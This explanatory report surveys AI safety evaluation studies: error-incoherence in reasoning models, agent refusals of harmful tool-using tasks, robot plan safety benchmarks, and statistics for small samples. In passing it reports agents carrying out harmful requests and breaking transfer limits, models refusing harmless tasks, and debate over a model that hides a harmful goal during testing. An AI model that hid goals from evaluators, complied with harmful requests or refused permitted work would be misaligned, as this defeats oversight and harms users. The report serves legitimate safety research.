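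Hägele and colleagues wanted to predict how very capable AI will fail. If a model pursues a goal its developers did not intend, it should repeatedly produce the same wrong outcome, but if it has no stable goal, it should fail differently each time. They compare such erratic failures to industrial accidents, giving the example of an AI running a nuclear power plant that gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

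### Bias and variance over repeated attempts

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into two parts:

error = squared bias + variance

The squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. The variance measures how much the individual attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

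Suppose a model answers two questions many times, and each question has one tempting wrong option. The model picks it in 10% of attempts at the first question and 30% of attempts at the second. To calculate the bias, write each answer as a pair of numbers, with 1 for the option the model picked and 0 for the other. On the first question the average answer is (0.9, 0.1) and the correct answer is (1, 0), so the squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The full results are:

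| | Wrong attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Question 2 | 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Average | 20% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The error-incoherence is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. It would be 0% if the model repeated the same wrong answers every time, and close to 100% if it made only rare slips on questions it usually gets right. A low figure doesn't mean a model is good, because a model that got every question wrong would also score 0% if its answer to each question never changed.

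### Results by length of reasoning

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts at each question in four tests:

| Test | Subject | What counts as error | Measure of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Wrong options | Amount of text written |
| MMLU | General knowledge | Wrong options | Amount of text written |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in existing code | Failed automatic tests | Number of actions |
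| Model-Written Evals | AI conduct, such as accepting shutdown | Answers other than the one labelled safe | Amount of text written |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the 30 attempts used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from changes in the prompt rather than from chance.

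They sorted the questions by the model's average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups and calculated the error-incoherence of each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model they tested on the science and coding tasks, but faster for some models than others. On the coding tasks, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence overall but the steepest rise. Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones were more accurate.

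The evidence on AI conduct is weaker. Hägele and colleagues describe these results as noisier, and for the multiple-choice version they show only the sets of questions with a noticeable trend. When they removed the answer options, they had no fixed target for calculating bias, so they measured only how much the meaning of the answers varied, which generally increased with longer reasoning. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt, but they chose that example for its unusually high variance.

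A model can make more mistakes on harder tasks without those mistakes becoming less consistent. For example, a model with a false belief about chemistry will give the same wrong answer every time. This answers a commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 critique by the blogger RobertM, who considers the paper's main result trivial because models naturally make more mistakes on harder tasks. In the example above, the error-incoherence of each question equals its share of correct attempts, 90% and 70%. If greater difficulty only lowered the success rate on every question, error-incoherence would fall. For it to rise, the errors on the short questions must be more concentrated on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong, or the errors on the long ones must be spread over more options.

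Some of the consistent errors on short questions may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a good model's right answer is marked wrong every time, which counts as a consistent error. Hägele and colleagues assume that the keys contain no mistakes. A few bad questions can account for much of the error in an easy stratum, so someone should check the questions that strong models always fail.

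### Shorter and longer attempts at the same question

Sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty, because accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer. To hold the question fixed, Hägele and colleagues compared the longer half of the attempts at each GPQA question with the shorter half. They did the same for each coding task, measuring length by the number of actions. In both tests, the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

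This rules out the explanation that long reasoning merely occurs on different questions, but it does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A question may have one quick argument for a single answer and several lengthy arguments for different answers. Short attempts would then agree and long ones would disagree, whichever model was answering. A model may also write more because earlier steps in its reasoning have already failed. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) supports this view, finding that the share of failed steps in a model's reasoning predicts errors better than length does.

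A better test of whether longer reasoning causes inconsistent errors is to raise the same model's reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much it reasons. Raising it improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself made errors inconsistent, error-incoherence should have increased.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, collecting eight answers to each question in five benchmarks. Two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on GPQA's hardest subset, for example, the rate rose from 65% to 77%. The result also held in all nine comparisons that had enough questions on which both modes made at least two errors.

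The two experiments tested different changes, turning reasoning on and letting it run longer, and used different measures, matching wrong answers and error-incoherence. But both suggest that more reasoning does not in itself make a model's errors less consistent. An unusually long attempt is more likely a sign that the model is having trouble with the question.

Pooling answers reduced error-incoherence much more than larger budgets did. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. In theory, averaging leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance by the number of answers, and their results followed this pattern. In the two-question example, it would have the following effect:

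| Answers averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 23% |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 9% |

Pooling removes inconsistent errors and leaves the errors the model makes consistently. It works for exam questions but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

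### Length as a measure of difficulty

Reasoning length is a model-based measure of difficulty, like the solve times for Terminal Bench, but here it comes from the same attempts as the errors. A model that is unsure between two answers may go back and forth, write more and settle on different answers in different attempts. Its uncertainty would then cause both the length and the inconsistency, and plotting one against the other would show little about the questions.

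Some evidence suggests that reasoning length reflects the question. Hägele and colleagues found that models from different companies tended to reason longest on the same questions. But length hardly differed between the three hardest of GPQA's human-labeled difficulty levels. That might be a fault of the labels, since people and models often find different questions hard.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested the link between reasoning length and difficulty on mazes, where they could calculate difficulty exactly. They trained a small language model on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it. The number of steps is a task-based measure of difficulty. The length of the model's reasoning roughly tracked this number on new mazes of the same type, but not at all on mazes of a quite different type. On the easiest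 problems, which were grids without walls, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100, and on some it kept writing until it reached its limit.

Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's reasoning reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation the problem needs. Their results come from a small model trained only on mazes and may not apply well to large commercial models. Still, they suggest another reason why different companies' models reason longest on the same questions: the models learned from much of the same text, so the same questions may be unfamiliar to all of them.

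The relationship between answer length and accuracy can also differ between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' answers to the MATH-500 benchmark into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% at moderate lengths and fell to 44.4% in the longest group. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell much less, and its longest answers were not its least accurate. The longest tenth of answers would therefore not be a comparable stratum across the two models.

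One remedy is to group the questions by the length of a single reference model's reasoning, so that every model is evaluated on the same groups. Hägele and colleagues did this when they compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, using the reasoning lengths from the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. A question then stays in the same group even if a smaller model has trouble with it and reasons for longer.

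However, the 32-billion-parameter reference model was also one of the models under test. If long reasoning is partly a symptom of confusion, the "hardest" stratum contains the questions that happened to confuse that model, which may not be the ones that most confused the smaller models. The reference model's errors would then look especially inconsistent in that stratum and especially consistent in the easiest one, which could produce part of the pattern that Hägele and colleagues report. They could check for this bias by taking reasoning lengths from a model outside the family, much as Lin and colleagues recomputed difficulty bands without the model under test. Even an outside model's reasoning length might measure unfamiliarity more than difficulty, so the time humans take or graded demand levels would make a stronger test.

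### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every difficulty group of MMLU. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. Squared bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. GPQA showed a similar pattern.

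Faulty answer keys could explain part of the fall on easy questions. A larger model makes fewer slips on questions with correct keys, so questions with wrong keys would make up a larger share of its remaining errors, and it would be marked wrong on those every time.

The rise on the hardest questions is weaker evidence. RobertM considers it noise, and points out that error-incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size in four of the five strata and rose only slightly in the hardest. Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that more capable systems did make less consistent errors in two other comparisons. One was a small survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence or coherence, so it measured impressions rather than errors. The other was an experiment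 with very small models trained to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more basic problem with comparing sizes. When each attempt gives a single letter, the study's main measure is roughly

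error-incoherence ≈ attempts that depart from the model's usual answer / wrong attempts

It can therefore rise simply because a model stops getting some questions wrong every time. Suppose two models each make ten attempts at ten hard questions:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 5 | 1 |
| Success rate on the other questions | 60% | 90% |
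| Wrong attempts out of 100 | 70 | 19 |
| Departures from the usual answer | 20 | 9 |
| Error-incoherence | 29% | 47% |

The large model changes its answer less than half as often, yet its error-incoherence is higher. Graham and colleagues found the same pattern in the study's own data. They calculated four other measures on the hardest fifth of MMLU, including how often two attempts at a question disagree. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Larger models therefore give more consistent answers to hard questions, even where inconsistency accounts for a larger share of their remaining errors.

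This objection does not explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. Accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, and by the same arithmetic, lower accuracy would tend to reduce error-incoherence.

To compare models, evaluators could use a measure of consistency that depends less on ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides the variance between attempts by the largest variance possible at the agent's accuracy. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks would be least consistent if it had a 60% chance of completing each task, and perfectly consistent if it completed the same tasks on every attempt.

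### Exam errors and misaligned goals

Even a sound measure of inconsistency on exam questions may be poor evidence about a model's goals. RobertM objects that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a propensity. A model that always picks the same wrong answer in chemistry probably lacks knowledge, and its errors don't suggest a harmful goal. The same objection applies to the optimiser experiment, where Hägele and colleagues suggest that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The smaller models may have missed the target only because they could not do the calculation.

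RobertM also argues that the study overlooks a model that hides a harmful goal during testing. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model belongs among the consistent failures, because it would reliably bring about an outcome its developers do not want. That reasonably describes what the model would eventually do. But if it gave the desired answers throughout the test, it would have almost no measured error, and its error-incoherence would not reveal the goal.

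Some commenters defended a weaker version of the study's argument. They said that a competent system with the wrong goal should know which action best serves that goal and take it every time, so erratic failures are some evidence that a system is not of this kind. One of them called this evidence extremely weak. Another pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to act unpredictably, so a skilled player would appear highly inconsistent.

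The authors have accepted part of the criticism. One wrote that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. They later changed the term "incoherence" to "error-incoherence", though the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the conference website still uses the original. They also revised their blog post to clarify that the measure describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes.

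Hägele and colleagues advise giving relatively more attention to reward hacking and badly chosen training goals. They expect errors from rewarding the wrong thing to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue the wrong goal more consistently. Their tests can't show how large these errors would be, because the tasks they chose have well-defined correct outcomes.

### Newer models

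Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, on 175 short questions on topics such as drink-driving, keeping a stranger's cash and escaping developers' control. They chose questions with one clear reading and either high stakes or an obviously better answer. Each model answered each question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The share of questions on which a model took only one position ranged from 71% to 94%.

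This suggests that some of the inconsistency in other studies comes from ambiguous questions or from forced choices when a model has no reason to prefer one option. Sonnet 4's switching on the disconnection question might be an example. But Graham and colleagues used deliberately clear questions and disabled reasoning or kept it low in the models that offered it, so they did not test whether errors become less consistent on problems that need long reasoning.

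Current models' results on the same difficult task still vary considerably from run to run. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each task and gave partial credit. Claude Fable 5.1's average score over the whole benchmark was the most stable across runs, but its scores on individual tasks varied the most, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points, compared with 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and in all five runs on 9, while GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 and in all five runs on 15. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would therefore do better with Opus 5.5, while someone who has to rely on a single attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

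## Dangerous requests and robot plans of rising complexity

Most of the errors that Hägele and colleagues counted, such as wrong answers on a science test, harm nobody. Two other studies use tasks where failure means harm. In one, an AI agent receives a harmful request, such as to commit fraud, and should refuse. In the other, a robot receives an ordinary instruction and should carry it out without hurting anyone. Complexity had no consistent effect on refusals. Longer plans mainly made the robots' tasks harder to complete, while other features made them harder to complete safely.

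### A grid of harmful requests

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, built a benchmark called OASIS with 375 harmful tasks for AI agents. They graded each task on complexity, which depends on how many tools the agent has to use in sequence, and on concealment, which depends on how much the request hides its harmful aim. Each scale has three levels, giving nine combinations with 40 to 44 tasks in each. The benchmark also includes 60 harmless tasks, 20 at each level of complexity, to catch agents that refuse too much.

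Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model wrote the tasks. Six experts then checked them and marked which steps were harmful. The agents worked in a simulation with 53 general tools, such as web search and email, that returned prepared results.

Every agent attempted the tasks in two set-ups. In the realistic one, it had to choose the tools itself. In the idealized one, it was told the right tool for each step and only had to fill in the details, such as what to search for. Ma and colleagues treat the difference in refusals as the effect of the work of using tools (refusal rates in per cent):

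| Model | Harmful tasks, realistic | Harmful tasks, idealized | Harmless tasks, realistic | Harmless tasks, idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 91.5 | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.0 | 95.2 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4 | 93.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9 | 73.1 | 15.0 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.5 | 63.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5 | 78.1 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
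| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2 | 70.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 | 8.3 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused 102 of the 375 harmful tasks when it had to choose the tools and 263 when it didn't. It refused only one of the 60 harmless tasks in each set-up, so it hadn't become more cautious about everything. General caution partly explains the change in GPT-5-Mini, since its refusals of harmless tasks rose from 10% to 35%.

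Ma and colleagues show the refusal rates in the nine cells as bars without printed numbers, but the patterns are clear. At nearly every level of complexity, models refused less as concealment increased. Complexity had no steady effect, though many models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more often on the most complex tasks than on the simplest.

The gap between the two set-ups was generally widest on the most complex tasks with medium concealment. GPT-5, one of the more robust models, had a large gap mainly on those tasks, which its overall refusal rate of 78% does not show.

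### Failures that look like refusals

Ma and colleagues call the higher refusal rates on complex tasks a "Complexity Paradox". They argue that the agents only seem safer, because the tasks exceed their planning ability and the resulting failures count as refusals.

The harmless tasks offer a rough check on this explanation. If planning failures count as refusals, agents should also seem to refuse complex harmless tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 2 of the 60 harmless tasks in the realistic set-up, so it refused at most 2 of the 20 most complex ones. Planning failures therefore probably explain few of its refusals, unless the harmful tasks were much harder to carry out. Ma and colleagues raise another possibility in their introduction, that a plan with many steps may give the agent more clues to what the user wants.

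The refusal rate also counts a refusal halfway through a task the same as one at the start. GPT-5 refused 19% of the harmful tasks before starting and another 57% partway through. No model except GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini refused midway in more than 6% of tasks. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of agents given very long prompts, suggests that late refusals may occur because early steps, such as a search, also have innocent uses.

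Ma and colleagues measured harm as the share of a task's harmful steps that each agent carried out. This share averaged 14% for GPT-5 and 69% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. They attribute GPT-5's low figure to its habit of stopping midway. However, the eight models rank in exactly the same order by total refusals as by harm, while ranking them by late refusals gives a different order. How often an agent refuses therefore seems to matter more than when it refuses.

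### Distraction, misunderstanding or training

Ma and colleagues favour distraction as the reason a model refuses less when it has to choose its own tools. On this account, planning takes up capacity the model would otherwise use to consider safety. Their comparison can't establish this, because the idealized set-up also gives the model the names of the right tools, which may reveal where a task is heading and so make the harm easier to see.

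Misunderstanding is a less likely cause. Before the tasks began, Ma and colleagues asked each model whether the harmful tasks could cause harm, and the models put the probability above 99%. The models could therefore identify the harm when asked, but this doesn't prove that they identified it unprompted. A model that rated every task as potentially harmful would also pass this check.

Better evidence comes from Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests under several conditions. Three of the models show the range of results (refusal rates in per cent):

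| Model | No tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 85.0 | 78.0 |

Refusals fell in all eight models as soon as tools were visible, even though the instructions still asked for an answer in words, so the work of carrying out a plan can't easily explain the drop. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity still differed clearly between harmful and harmless requests. With tools present, however, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused. This is strong evidence that misunderstanding didn't cause the drop, at least for openly harmful requests.

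The results fit the third explanation, that models learn to refuse in conversation and the habit carries over poorly to tool use. Training for agent work may even weaken the habit. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that models refused fewer harmful tasks after further training on agent tasks that appeared harmless. In OASIS, the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B are the same size and had the same tools, but Instruct refused 74% of the harmful tasks and Thinking refused 27%. Ma and colleagues suspect that training for complex planning damaged the Thinking version's safety, although the two versions also differ in how much they reason before acting.

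Distraction may still add to the problem. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) had two older models handle bank transfers limited to $1,000 each. Llama 3.1 70B broke or tried to break the rules in 63% of plain requests and 82% of requests that first required some arithmetic. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 0% and 57%. Without tools, Llama never suggested breaking the rules, but Mistral did so in 18% of the arithmetic cases, mostly because it misread them. Misunderstanding probably also accounts for some of Mistral's violations with tools.

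None of these experiments isolates the effect of distraction. To do that, an evaluator would have to keep the request and the visible tools the same and change only how much planning the task takes. OASIS uses different requests at each level of complexity.

### Robot plans that work but do harm

When a request is harmless, checking whether the robot refuses it is the wrong test of safety. A robot told to put down a knife while a child is nearby can leave it on the table or put it in a drawer. Both plans follow the instruction, but the first leaves the knife within the child's reach.

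*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 such tasks based on household planning tasks, hospital injury records and a database of social norms. For each task, a language model receives a formal description of the robot's surroundings, possible actions and goal, and writes a plan. The description includes relevant facts, such as a child standing near the table, but not which actions are dangerous.

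The supplement, *DESPITE*, works through a task based on the injury record of a ten-year-old who cut a finger on a knife. The robot has to throw away a sharp knife lying on a cluttered counter. Three possible plans show what the benchmark measures:

| How the robot picks up the knife | Plan works | Plan is safe | Model avoided the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the blade | Yes | No | No |
| Locates the handle, then grasps it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
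| Tries to grasp the handle without locating it | No | No | Yes |

A program checks every plan, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion. Feasibility is the share of tasks for which a model's plan reaches the goal, and safety is the share for which it does so without triggering a danger. The last column shows what Zhang and colleagues call safety intention, or awareness of danger. To measure it, the program supplies whatever conditions a failed plan was missing and checks whether the plan would then trigger a danger. The third robot, for example, never gets hold of the knife, but the model still chooses the safer action.

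This measure addresses the problem that complicates refusal rates in OASIS, because a model gets no credit for avoiding a danger it merely failed to reach. It is still an imperfect measure of awareness, since a plan too muddled to include the dangerous action also counts as avoiding it.

### Feasibility times awareness

A model's safety rate is its feasibility multiplied by the share of its workable plans that are safe. Zhang and colleagues found that awareness, measured on all plans, is a good substitute for the second factor:

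safety ≈ feasibility × awareness of danger

Suppose a model makes a workable plan for 90% of tasks and avoids the danger in half of them. It should complete about 45% of the tasks safely (0.9 × 0.5). Perfect planning would raise this only to 50%, while avoiding the danger in 80% of tasks would raise it to 72%. Developers can therefore use the two separate rates to decide which skill to work on.

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks in November 2025. Some of the results were (in per cent):

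| Model | Feasibility | Awareness | Product | Actual safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 50.3 | 46.8 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5 | 52.0 | 27.3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.2 | 47.2 | 25.1 | 16.8 |
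| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 41.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best planner. It failed to produce a workable plan for 0.4% of the tasks, but its plans for another 28.3% were workable and dangerous.

Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of about 27 percentage points in feasibility but only 4.5 in awareness. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. A developer who tracked only the safety rate could easily mistake this for better judgement about danger. The open models' awareness scores, between 38% and 57%, are close to what a model would get by choosing at random between a safe route and a dangerous one.

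The product explains 99% of the variation in safety across the 23 models, but much of that fit follows from the definitions. When a plan works, the program has nothing to supply, so it gives the same result for awareness and safety. The product therefore has to be close to the actual safety rate for a model whose plans nearly all work, while both are near zero for a model whose plans almost never do.

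Models in the middle give a better test, and for them the product is too high. It predicts that Qwen3-Coder would complete 25% of the tasks safely, but the actual rate was 17%. Only about 32% of its workable plans avoided the danger, compared with about 65% of its unworkable ones. This may be because Zhang and colleagues picked tasks on which other models' plans had failed or been dangerous, which could make workable plans for these tasks dangerous unusually often. The product is more accurate on the full benchmark, where it predicts 49.7% for Llama-4-Maverick, whose actual rate was 49.9%.

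### Two difficulty scores for each task

To find out what makes a task hard, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on all 12,279 tasks. They defined a task's difficulty as the share of models that failed it, calculated separately for feasibility, safety and awareness.

Suppose seven models attempt a task. One makes a plan that doesn't work, five make workable but dangerous plans, and one makes a safe plan. The feasibility difficulty is 1/7, or 0.14, and the safety difficulty is 6/7, or 0.86. If the plan that didn't work would have avoided the danger, the awareness difficulty is 5/7, or 0.71.

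The two main scores often differ. All seven models made a workable plan for 4,708 tasks, but all seven made a safe plan for only 1,399 of them. The other 3,309 were as easy as possible to complete, yet at least one model's plan for each was dangerous. No model made a safe plan for 510 tasks, although at least two models made a workable plan for each.

A task can therefore be easy to complete and hard to complete safely. An evaluator who measured general difficulty by the panel's success in reaching the goal would put all 4,708 DESPITE tasks in the easiest stratum. Most of them led at least one model into danger, but the breakdown would not show which ones. The factor analysis of safety benchmarks showed that a model can be strong on one kind of safety and weak on another, and DESPITE shows a similar split between reaching a task's goal and doing so safely.

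### What makes a task hard to complete safely

Zhang and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest tasks on each score:

| Average, easiest → hardest tasks | By feasibility | By safety | By awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the plan | 4.60 → 6.45 | 4.58 → 5.64 | 4.86 → 5.28 |
| Extra actions for a safe plan | 1.01 → 0.85 | 0.59 → 1.39 | 0.38 → 1.34 |
| Share of tasks with social dangers | 29% → 12% | 18% → 40% | 16% → 43% |

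Plan length mainly affects feasibility. The easiest and hardest tasks differ in plan length by 0.99 standard deviations for feasibility, 0.51 for safety and 0.21 for awareness. Safety falls in between because an unworkable plan can't be safe, so anything that makes planning harder also makes a safe plan less likely.

The number of extra actions is the difference in length between a safe reference plan and a dangerous one. In the knife task, the safe plan needs one more action, locating the handle. The number of extra actions is almost unrelated to feasibility (−0.12 standard deviations) but clearly related to safety (0.57) and awareness (0.63). This makes sense if models tend to take the most direct route to the goal, which is more often dangerous when safety takes additional steps. Sometimes the safe plan is shorter, as when food is already warm and reheating it would be unnecessary and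 risky.

Social dangers include invading someone's privacy and interrupting a church service. Plans for tasks with these dangers average 4.3 actions, compared with 5.2 for tasks with physical dangers. But for 79% of the tasks with social dangers, at least one of the 23 models made a workable, dangerous plan, compared with 63% of the tasks with physical dangers. In one example, a robot has to look for metal objects in a backyard. The direct plan is to go there and start scanning, while the safe plan is to ask the homeowner first. Sorting tasks by plan length would tend to put such cases among the easy ones.

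In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the robot's options in the descriptions of 50 tasks, leaving the goals and dangers unchanged. GPT-5-mini's feasibility barely changed, from 97.3% to an average of 97.1%, but its awareness of danger fell from 89.3% to 64.9%. Measuring feasibility alone would have missed this drop. Awareness fell for all seven models in the experiment. Adding irrelevant objects lowered GPT-5-mini's awareness much less, to 83.0%. The experiment gives more direct evidence of distraction than OASIS does, because the task itself stays the same.

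Plan length may matter more for safety when each step can bring a new danger. DESPITE's plans average about five actions. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on household tasks that require about 22 steps on average, in scenes with about 12 hazards. GPT-5-mini recognised 97.4% of unsafe actions when asked to judge single actions. If it avoided each of 12 hazards independently with that probability, it would avoid all of them only about 73% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78.2% of the long tasks safely, and every other model stayed below 65%. Some of that shortfall reflects failed plans, but the number of hazards alone could account for a good part of it. Evaluators should therefore record both the number of steps and the number of hazards in each task.

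### Scores from the models' own failures

DESPITE's difficulty scores come from models' failures, so they have the usual circularity of model-based difficulty. This affects one of the study's main comparisons, in which Zhang and colleagues report that reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's feasibility on the 1,044 hard tasks by 48 percentage points, from 51.4% to 99.3%. The version without reasoning was on the panel, so its own failures helped select those tasks. On the full benchmark, it made a workable plan for 78.3% of tasks, so reasoning could add at most 22 points.

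Failures can also reflect doubtful labels. People disagree more about manners and privacy than about dangers such as burns, and the human reviewers rejected 55% of the candidate tasks drawn from the database of social norms. Tasks from that database make up 39% of the benchmark but 52% of the 510 tasks for which no panel model made a safe plan. Some of the plans judged unsafe may break a rule that many people would not insist on.

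Plan length and the number of extra actions avoid the circularity because both come from reference plans that planning software produced. Like the torque score for humanoid motions, they are available before anyone tests the models. Zhang and colleagues have released the tasks with both kinds of reference plan, so evaluators could break down each model's rate of dangerous plans by the number of extra actions that safety requires. That would show whether a particular model produces dangerous plans more often when the safe plan is longer.

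## Sample sizes, confounding and the data that must be published

DESPITE has 12,279 tasks, enough to split into many strata. Most safety experiments are far smaller. In the TextArena games, for example, each model played each game only 10 times at each level of difficulty. Small samples leave the rate in each stratum uncertain, and even a clear trend may be caused by something other than difficulty.

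### Intervals for small strata

If a model misbehaves in 3 of 10 runs at one level of difficulty, the observed rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. If the model misbehaves in none of 50 runs, its true rate could still be near 6%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of not misbehaving in any of 50 runs.

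The formula that most evaluators learn first breaks down on such results:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of runs)

For 0 of 50, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the model were certainly safe. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on simulated results. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with smaller samples they did so even less often. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which gives the 11% to 60% above. They also warn that splitting a large benchmark turns it into a set of small ones. FrontierMath has about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

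Here is an invented test of 200 tasks, split into five equal strata, with Wilson intervals:

| Stratum | Runs with misbehaviour | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4.0–23.1% |
| 2 | 6 of 40 | 15% | 7.1–29.1% |
| 3 | 8 of 40 | 20% | 10.5–34.8% |
| 4 | 10 of 40 | 25% | 14.2–40.2% |
| 5 (hardest) | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18.1–45.4% |
| All | 40 of 200 | 20% | 15.0–26.1% |

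The interval for the whole test is 11 percentage points wide, while those for the strata are 19 to 27 points wide. The evaluator would need about five times as many tasks to get an interval 11 points wide in every stratum.

The rates for the easiest and hardest strata probably differ, even though their intervals overlap. The difference is 20 points, with an interval from about 2 to 37. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends calculating intervals for differences instead of comparing error bars by eye. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

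Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, worked this out for robots tested on randomly arranged shelves. Applied to tasks, their formula is

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance within a task / attempts per task) / number of tasks

Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of runs on average, and its rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 runs, 10 attempts at each of 10 tasks give a standard error of about 10 points on the average rate, while one attempt at each of 100 tasks gives about 4.6 points.

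Repetition is enough if the evaluator wants to know only about those 10 tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, calls performance on the tested tasks benchmark accuracy and performance on the wider population of similar questions generalized accuracy. Most statements about how a model behaves on "hard tasks" are about generalized accuracy, so their intervals have to account for the choice of tasks.

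### Strata or a fitted curve

Each interval in the table includes the overall rate of 20%, so no single stratum differs clearly from that rate. But a test for a steady trend across all 200 tasks gives a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that if difficulty made no difference, a trend at least this strong would appear in only about 1% of experiments. A fitted curve can also help detect such a trend, because it uses every task to estimate a single slope.

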